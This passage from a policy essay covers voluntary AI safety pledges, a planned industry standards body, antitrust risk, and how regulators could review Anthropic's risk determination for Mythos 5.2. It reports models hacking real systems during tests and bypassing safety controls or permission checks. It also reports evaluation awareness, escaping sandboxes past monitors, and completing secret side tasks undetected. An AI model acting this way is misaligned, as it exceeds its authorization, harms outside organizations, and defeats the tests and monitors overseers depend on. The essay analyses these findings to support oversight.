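- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended."
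- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people.

The promise about hacking came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An internal team with a direct line to the board might make such warnings harder to ignore.

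The auditor's job has the same limit as the audits in Google's proposal. If a company plans to check one conversation in a thousand for signs of misuse, the auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether that is enough.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that broke the agreement would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could matter a good deal to companies that want government contracts, but it is unpredictable, and a president could overlook a violation by a company he likes.

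In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force met the six companies on December 3, and they agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

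These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. But the pledges are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some auditors are uneasy too. The head of the audit firm Schellman asked who would audit the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them. Both work for firms that could profit from stricter audit rules, but their worry is reasonable because each AI company chooses its own auditor.

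### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body in September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that work on such a body was under way (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

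The companies first wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after the draft executive order stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives.

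Like the federally supervised proposals, the plan is modeled on FINRA. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unsettled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

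Certifying auditors would fill one of the gaps in the Joint Commitment, but the companies have promised to hire their auditors by December 31, possibly before the Authority exists.

### What a private body can and cannot do

| | The Council before 2005 | Joint Commitment | Standards Authority, as planned | NERC since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The Council, using its members' criteria | Each company, for itself | The Authority | NERC, with FERC's approval |
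| Does the law require companies to follow them? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What happens to a company that doesn't? | Pressure from other companies | Nothing specified | Not settled | NERC can fine it |
| What does the government do? | Recommended forming the Council | Signed the pact and agreed on deadlines | Nothing planned | FERC reviews standards and penalties |

A private body needs no statute to hire engineers, write tests, collect accident reports and publish the results. It can certify auditors and withdraw the certificates of bad ones. Its members can sign contracts that let it inspect and fine them. Customers and insurers could give its certificates weight by refusing to deal with developers that don't have one. The nondelegation doctrine would not restrict it, because it would use no government power.

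The Authority cannot make anyone join. When stockbrokers tried a voluntary association in the 1930s, fewer than a third of dealers joined. The Authority has three known backers, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). About two weeks later, Zuckerberg signed the Joint Commitment, which lets each company set its own standards. Voluntary arrangements often struggle to recruit members. They can attract more by asking less of them, but the companies that most need watching have the least reason to accept strict terms.

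Penalties are weak for a related reason. A member facing a large fine, or an order to hold back a model worth billions of dollars, can resign. FINRA can force a firm out of its industry by expelling it, because brokers generally have to belong to FINRA. The Authority could end a developer's membership but could not bar it from the AI industry.

Peer pressure might work better in AI than it did on the grid, because a few large developers can watch one another more easily than hundreds of power companies can. They also have a reason to do so, since an accident at one developer could lead to hostile laws for all of them. But power companies had a more direct incentive, because a careless neighbor could black out their own customers, and peer pressure was still not enough. AI developers also compete hard with one another, and the experts who called for abandoning voluntary grid rules in 1997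 and 1998 gave competition as the reason.

Lawsuits can supply some of the missing pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a court can award damages without deciding which tests a developer should have to pass next time.

A developer that disagrees with the Authority would have no agency to appeal to, whereas Lykos got the SEC to review his case after two FINRA tribunals had ruled against him. A developer could sue over its membership contract, but the court would probably ask whether the Authority had followed its own rules, not whether its biological-risk test was sound.

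Outsiders would have even less recourse. Susquehanna and Bloomberg could challenge private rule changes because the SEC had approved them, and the law requires the SEC to give reasons. If the Authority adopted a test that was too easy, a court would have no agency decision to review. People outside the industry could complain only to the Authority or to the press.

### Cooperation among competitors

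US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors about when a product is safe to sell may protect the public, keep out a rival, or do both.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Public statements in favor of the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail. But if the companies set up a body that decided together which models were ready for release, a future plaintiff could easily show that an agreement existed. Eleven days after the suit, Huang told reporters at the White House that developers were "moving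 together as one," a remark the plaintiffs might cite.

Competitors cannot rely on good intentions alone to defend an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. A shared test is easier to defend than such a ban because it can help customers compare products without limiting what anyone sells, but a joint slowdown would be much harder to defend.

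An agency above the private body can reduce this risk, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the exchange under antitrust law. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to the dealer's firm without giving the firm a hearing, and the SEC had no power at the time to review individual decisions of that kind. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had direct power over them and had actively supervised them. Supervision therefore protects an SRO as well as the public, and the Authority would lack that protection.

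The companies disagree about how much this matters. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show the companies what the government is likely to tolerate, but neither it nor the goodwill of the FTC chairman, who helps lead the White House task force, would stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested, would offer firmer protection, but the government would have to sponsor it.

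### The case for starting privately

The main argument for a private body is that the companies can create one now. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A statute could take years, as it did for the grid, while developers release new models every few months. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pact a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it "a start," and the pact leaves room for Congress to write its terms into law later.

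Starting early can also make a later law work sooner. When Congress acted in 2005, NERC already had a staff, an independent board and a body of voluntary standards, so FERC could approve the first mandatory standards less than two years after the Act passed. An agency starting from nothing would almost certainly have taken longer. A few years of running tests and collecting incident reports could give an AI regulator a similar head start, and the regulator would learn which tests had failed to predict trouble.

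The grid's history is less encouraging about how a private body gains official recognition. The Council had the design, the draft law and broad industry support by 1999, but Congress acted only after 50 million people lost power. A private body might even delay a law if it lets politicians believe that someone has dealt with the problem. Bill Gates and others said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

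The founders could also gain a lasting advantage. If Congress copied the Authority's rules as closely as it copied NERC's text, three companies would have written much of the law governing their competitors. The conditions in the 2005 Act partly guard against this, and the companies could adopt similar ones without waiting for Congress by giving independent directors control of the board, publishing draft tests for comment, and offering a hearing to any developer that disputes a result. The Council adopted its independent board about seven years before the law required one.

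## One AI risk determination tested under each standard of review

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after concluding that the model posed a low risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes settings. No federal agency or private body had to agree first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the same model is available to everyone as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

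### What Anthropic concluded

The conclusion is about misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Misuse by customers is a separate risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes eight ways in which a misaligned model with access to an organization's systems could make a catastrophe more likely. For example, it could sabotage safety research, plant hidden flaws in code, or copy itself to computers Anthropic does not control.

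That report predates Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic updates the argument in each new model's system card, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. The argument covers three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | How serious is the danger? | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
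| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Much of this depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. The lack of sabotage in Anthropic's monitoring records is good evidence that none took place if that claim is right, but much weaker evidence if it is wrong.

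Anthropic's evidence comes from pre-release tests, monitoring of its staff's use of the models, and analysis of the models' internal activity. One of the tests is an automated audit of the model's behavior.

The results for the previous model were fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that in the audit, the model misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5, another Claude model, but less than Mythos 5. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with permission checks turned off while trying to finish a user's task. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

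The same document gives a reason for caution. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, but raised the rating to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. In another test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

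### A model that can tell when it is being tested

Anthropic also acknowledged in its August report that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. A model that recognizes a test may behave well in it but differently elsewhere. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

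In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. They found strong signs in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). UK AISI found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's figure is higher partly because it includes cases whether or not the suspicion affected anything.

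Neither figure shows how much worse the model would behave if it suspected nothing. cheema argues that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of this, in either direction. If the engineers in the truck bridge example checked for overloaded trucks at a weigh station that drivers can see from a mile away, they could find few heavy trucks because most trucks are light or because the heavy ones took another road.

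The answer could greatly change what the tests establish. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no serious misbehavior. If all the tests are informative, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. But suppose the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it does. Then only 40 runs are informative, and the reviewer can rule out only rates above about 7 percent with the same confidence.

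AISI's other findings weaken the claim about covert capabilities. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing secret side tasks undetected, and called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

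These findings make Anthropic's conclusion less certain without showing that it is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk remained low. But Mowshowitz (2026) also called such ratings "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment.

### Who can check the conclusion today

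The main US law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As passed in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

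California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Thomas expects an AI body to pay one engineer roughly that much a year. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Mythos 5.2 turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic thought, the state would have to show more than an honest mistake. The act also doesn't let the state reject a model before release.

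*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind California's law. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. The report calls this a critical first step but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

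Outside evaluators can look more closely at a model only if its developer agrees. UK AISI tests models before release and is helping to develop best practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's work on different terms. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate that research. METR had ten business days to run tests on Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September (METR, 2026). It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

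METR staff reviewed the misalignment argument in the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as "relatively lightweight" and says it relied only on that report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

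Anthropic gave METR much more access for a separate investigation of the hacking incidents. METR could read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could extend it. These are good conditions for an outside reviewer, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could offer less next time.

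### A developer is not an SRO

| Layer | Finance | Mythos 5.2 today |
|---|---|---|
| Member firm | Broker-dealer | Anthropic |
| SRO | FINRA | Nobody, though the planned Standards Authority might do part of the job |
| Supervising agency | SEC | Nobody who can approve or reject the determination |
| Court | Reviews the SEC's decisions | Has no such agency decision to review |

Anthropic resembles a brokerage firm more than it resembles FINRA, because its own conduct and product are under review. METR and AISI are not equivalent to an SRO, because they do not write binding rules and cannot punish anyone.

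The match with a brokerage is imperfect because Anthropic also writes the safety framework that it applies to itself. Congress told FERC to give weight to NERC's expertise after making NERC independent of the companies it regulates. Anthropic lacks that independence because it is judging itself, so it should not automatically receive the same deference.

Even an SRO gets little deference when it judges its own business. The options clearing house was an SRO, but the D.C. Circuit would not let the SEC rely on the clearing house's own judgment of how much capital it needed. Similarly, power-plant owners now usually need a regional body's approval to be excused from freeze protection.

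Suppose an AI body has reviewed and accepted Anthropic's risk determination for Mythos 5.2, and a supervising agency must decide under each of the four standards whether to let that acceptance stand. If the agency defers at all, it defers to the AI body's judgment rather than Anthropic's.

### Independent findings

*Susquehanna* would require the agency to make its own finding that the risk is low. The agency could review Anthropic's analysis instead of repeating all the tests, but it would need to see transcripts, monitoring records and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. It would also need to know what "low" means, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance might both sound low.

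The audit results would probably stand if the agency checked a sample of the transcripts and found that Anthropic had scored them fairly. The claim that known misbehavior would do little harm might also stand, because the agency could read examples and judge whether the model was merely trying to finish its task.

A court would send the approval back if the agency had only repeated Anthropic's assurances. The approval would be most vulnerable on the claim that Anthropic has thought of all the important ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic can explain how it searched for them, but the agency would have to look for missing ones itself, or at least check how thorough the search was.

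Citing METR's review would not be enough either. The SEC had relied on unnamed experts whose work it had not seen. METR is a better source because its reviewers are named and their review is public, but they worked only from Anthropic's report. An agency that relied on that review alone would still be accepting Anthropic's account of its own test results without checking it.

### Review afresh

When the SEC reviews a penalty under section 19(e), it reads the record for itself and decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. An agency reviewing Mythos 5.2 this way would need the same evidence as under *Susquehanna*, but it would weigh that evidence itself instead of checking the AI body's analysis. It might defer to the AI body less on the facts than the SEC defers to FINRA. The SEC defers to FINRA on whether a witness was honest, but an agency could see most of what a model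 did by reading the test transcript.

This would work well for questions about the past, such as how often the model bypassed safety controls. It suits forecasts less well, because an agency could conclude that the risk is more likely than not low while believing there is a 40 percent chance that it isn't. That is too much doubt when the possible harm is a catastrophe, so Congress would need to require more confidence.

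It would also have to decide who has the burden of proof, because gaps in the evidence count against that party. In Lykos's case, the missing 24 minutes counted against FINRA, which had to prove that he cheated. If a developer had to prove that its model was safe, as an SRO must prove that a rule change is lawful, uncertainty about how the model behaves outside tests would count against the developer.

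On that basis, the agency would probably accept Anthropic's test results but reject its claims that the model lacks strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. These claims may be true, but too much of the evidence depends on tests that the model may recognize as tests. The agency could ask for better evidence or decide for itself that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low.

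Copying the SEC's powers exactly would be a mistake, because the SEC can only lower a penalty. An agency reviewing a risk determination would need the power to require either more safeguards or fewer.

### Due weight

Under the electricity statute's approach, the agency would still decide whether the risk was acceptable, but it would give weight to the AI body's technical expertise. The AI body would have to explain its technical reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion, because FERC has said it cannot give weight to expertise that is missing from the record.

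This treatment seems right for several questions that specialists are better placed to answer than most officials, such as how to interpret signs of suspicion inside a model, or whether a monitoring system would catch repeated attempts at sabotage. The agency could accept a detailed and convincing answer from the AI body even if the agency's own staff were inclined to disagree, as FERC did in the dispute over trees and power lines.

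The effect of test awareness is more like the western reserve standard, which FERC sent back because the data did not support the forecast. The agency might accept the rest of the argument but order Anthropic to measure how the model behaves without test awareness. Anthropic could try suppressing the internal signals of that awareness and repeating the same scenarios, or compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in monitored real-world use. The agency could set a deadline and let Anthropic choose the method, as FERC usually does.

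FERC often approves a flawed standard while NERC improves it, because rejecting it would leave a worse standard or none. A similar argument sometimes applies to AI, since blocking a new model leaves customers with older ones, which may behave worse. Mythos 5, for example, did worse than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's audit. But a new model is usually also more capable, so it could do more damage even if it misbehaves less often. Approval with a deadline would make sense only if someone could limit the damage in the meantime.

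### Claims about competitors

An AI statute could separate technical content from competition, as the electricity law does. The agency would give weight to technical findings but none to a developer's claim that rivals will release similar models anyway. The 2026 proposals do not include this separation.

A developer could use that claim to defend nearly any release. If each of three developers expects the other two to go ahead, all three can justify going ahead, and their predictions help bring about the release each considers inevitable. Developers also know little about their rivals' unreleased models, whereas an agency that reviewed every frontier model would know which companies were close to releasing something similar.

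Even if the agency gave the claim no weight, it could check for itself whether an equally dangerous model was already available to everyone. If one was, the agency could take into account that blocking another would do little to protect the public. FERC similarly considers a standard's effect on competition without deferring to NERC about it.

Some claims would be hard to classify. Suppose Anthropic argued that its safeguards were as good as any rival's and that stronger ones would drive customers to less careful companies. The AI body's specialists could help with the technical comparison between safeguards. But the prediction about customers concerns competition, and a body partly run by AI companies should get no deference on that. Utilities raised the same difficulty about voltage rules, and FERC decided to handle such questions case by case.

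### Substantial evidence

A court comes last and reviews the agency's finding rather than Anthropic's. It would need the record the agency used and the reasons it gave. Under the substantial-evidence test, the court would ask whether a reasonable person could find the risk low on that record.

A court would probably uphold the finding. Monitoring of the previous model found no long-term deception, and at least one demanding outside reader tentatively agrees with the rating. The court would not need to decide whether the model lacks strong covert capabilities. But if the agency had found that the evidence did not show a low risk, a court might well uphold that too, because under this test it upholds any reasonable finding. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what the agency decides.

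Anthropic made a related judgment about whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. A few days before the model's release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. A court could find either view reasonable, since the best estimate is just below a doubling and the upper estimate is well above it.

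Courts also check that an agency answered serious objections, which here would include test awareness. In the bond data case, the SEC lost because it failed to answer Bloomberg's objection about costs. An AI agency that ignored the 43 and 96 percent figures could lose for the same reason. After losing, it might keep the same rating and explain it better.

### How well the structure fits

An AI body would be easier to supervise because it would have few members. If a dozen developers each released four important models a year, the agency would have 48 determinations to read, whereas the SEC has handled more than a thousand rule changes a year. Neutral reviewers would be harder to find. FINRA could find plenty of brokers with no stake in whether Lykos passed his exam, but many of the people who understand Anthropic's argument work for Anthropic or its rivals.

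Measurement is a more serious problem. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within a range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people. NERC could turn decades of engineering practice into standards, while an AI body would have to develop much of the science as it wrote the rules.

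Secret evidence is easier to deal with. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its risk report on an earlier model, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A statute could require every developer to give the agency at least that much. This would help the agency judge whether a published report leaves out serious problems, which public readers cannot do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." The clearing house's confidential papers, for example, revealed some directors' doubts about its plan. But the agency should publish as much as it safely can, because outsiders also find problems, as cheema did by reading Anthropic's system card.

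Expert reviewers are scarce, and their work can be dangerous. Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test by UK AISI. AISI then paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and took nearly two months to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a developer had needed AISI's approval during that time, it would have had to wait or release a model without the full set of tests.

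Review may be practical only if it is fast. FERC took at least three and a half months to review each version of the cold-weather standard, while 69 days passed between Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 and the release of Mythos 5.2. A model might therefore be out of date before a similar review ended. But reviewers can start before a developer is ready to release. METR recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before the release. METR had tested an early version, so someone would still have to check whether later training had changed anything important.

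An agency that waited for a release to review a model could also be too late. Anthropic argues in its August report that its internal use of models is more likely to lead to catastrophe than customers' use. In mid-July, it was using its most capable model only internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The model's most worrying behavior appeared only during later internal use. An agency would therefore need to approve internal use too, and to keep receiving monitoring results afterwards. FERC's reporting orders are a closer precedent for this than the SEC's one-time approvals.

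Finally, reviewers can take more risks with decisions they can reverse. The D.C. Circuit left the clearing house's plan in force while the SEC reconsidered it, because the parties could unwind the plan later. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as it did when it temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer. It could not easily recover a model that had copied itself elsewhere, and no one could undo deaths from a catastrophe. An agency might therefore allow a release while it reviews dangers that people could notice and stop, but delay the release until it finishes its review when a single failure could be irreversible.

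### The best case for the structure

A layered system would make it harder for a weak argument to pass unexamined. The AI body could hire people to read thousands of transcripts, the agency could check their work, and a court could check that the agency had answered the main objections. Under each of the four standards, someone would have good reason to ask how much Mythos 5.2's behavior changes when it suspects a test. No US authority can currently require Anthropic to answer that question before a release.

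Outside scrutiny helped even before the reviewers started reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. It might have found the fourth incident anyway, but preparing for METR gave it a reason to look again.

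Under this structure, scrutiny would also depend less on the company's goodwill. Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence against its own conclusion, but a less open developer might publish very little. If every developer had to meet the same requirements, Anthropic would not put itself at a disadvantage by being open.

### The best case against it

The four standards grew out of reviews of rules, penalties and business plans, whereas a judgment about a new model is a forecast about a rare event. The forecast relies on tests that the model may detect, and a newer model may replace it within ten weeks. The AI body might trust Anthropic's results, the agency might give weight to the AI body's judgment, and the court might defer to the agency, so all three reviews could rely on the same weak tests. The public would then hear that three institutions had checked the model, although nobody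 had found out how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

The private self-regulatory body is the easiest part of this structure to criticize. For the electric grid, NERC contributes knowledge from hundreds of companies. An AI body with a dozen members would add fewer independent experts, and its industry directors would have a financial interest in most of its decisions. A government agency with its own evaluators could read the same transcripts and reach a decision with one fewer round of review.

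That agency would still have to deal with test awareness, and it would have to hire specialists at government salaries. Weak tests are therefore a reason to doubt any reviewer's approval, while the conflicts of interest and extra delay are objections specific to placing an SRO between the agency and developers.
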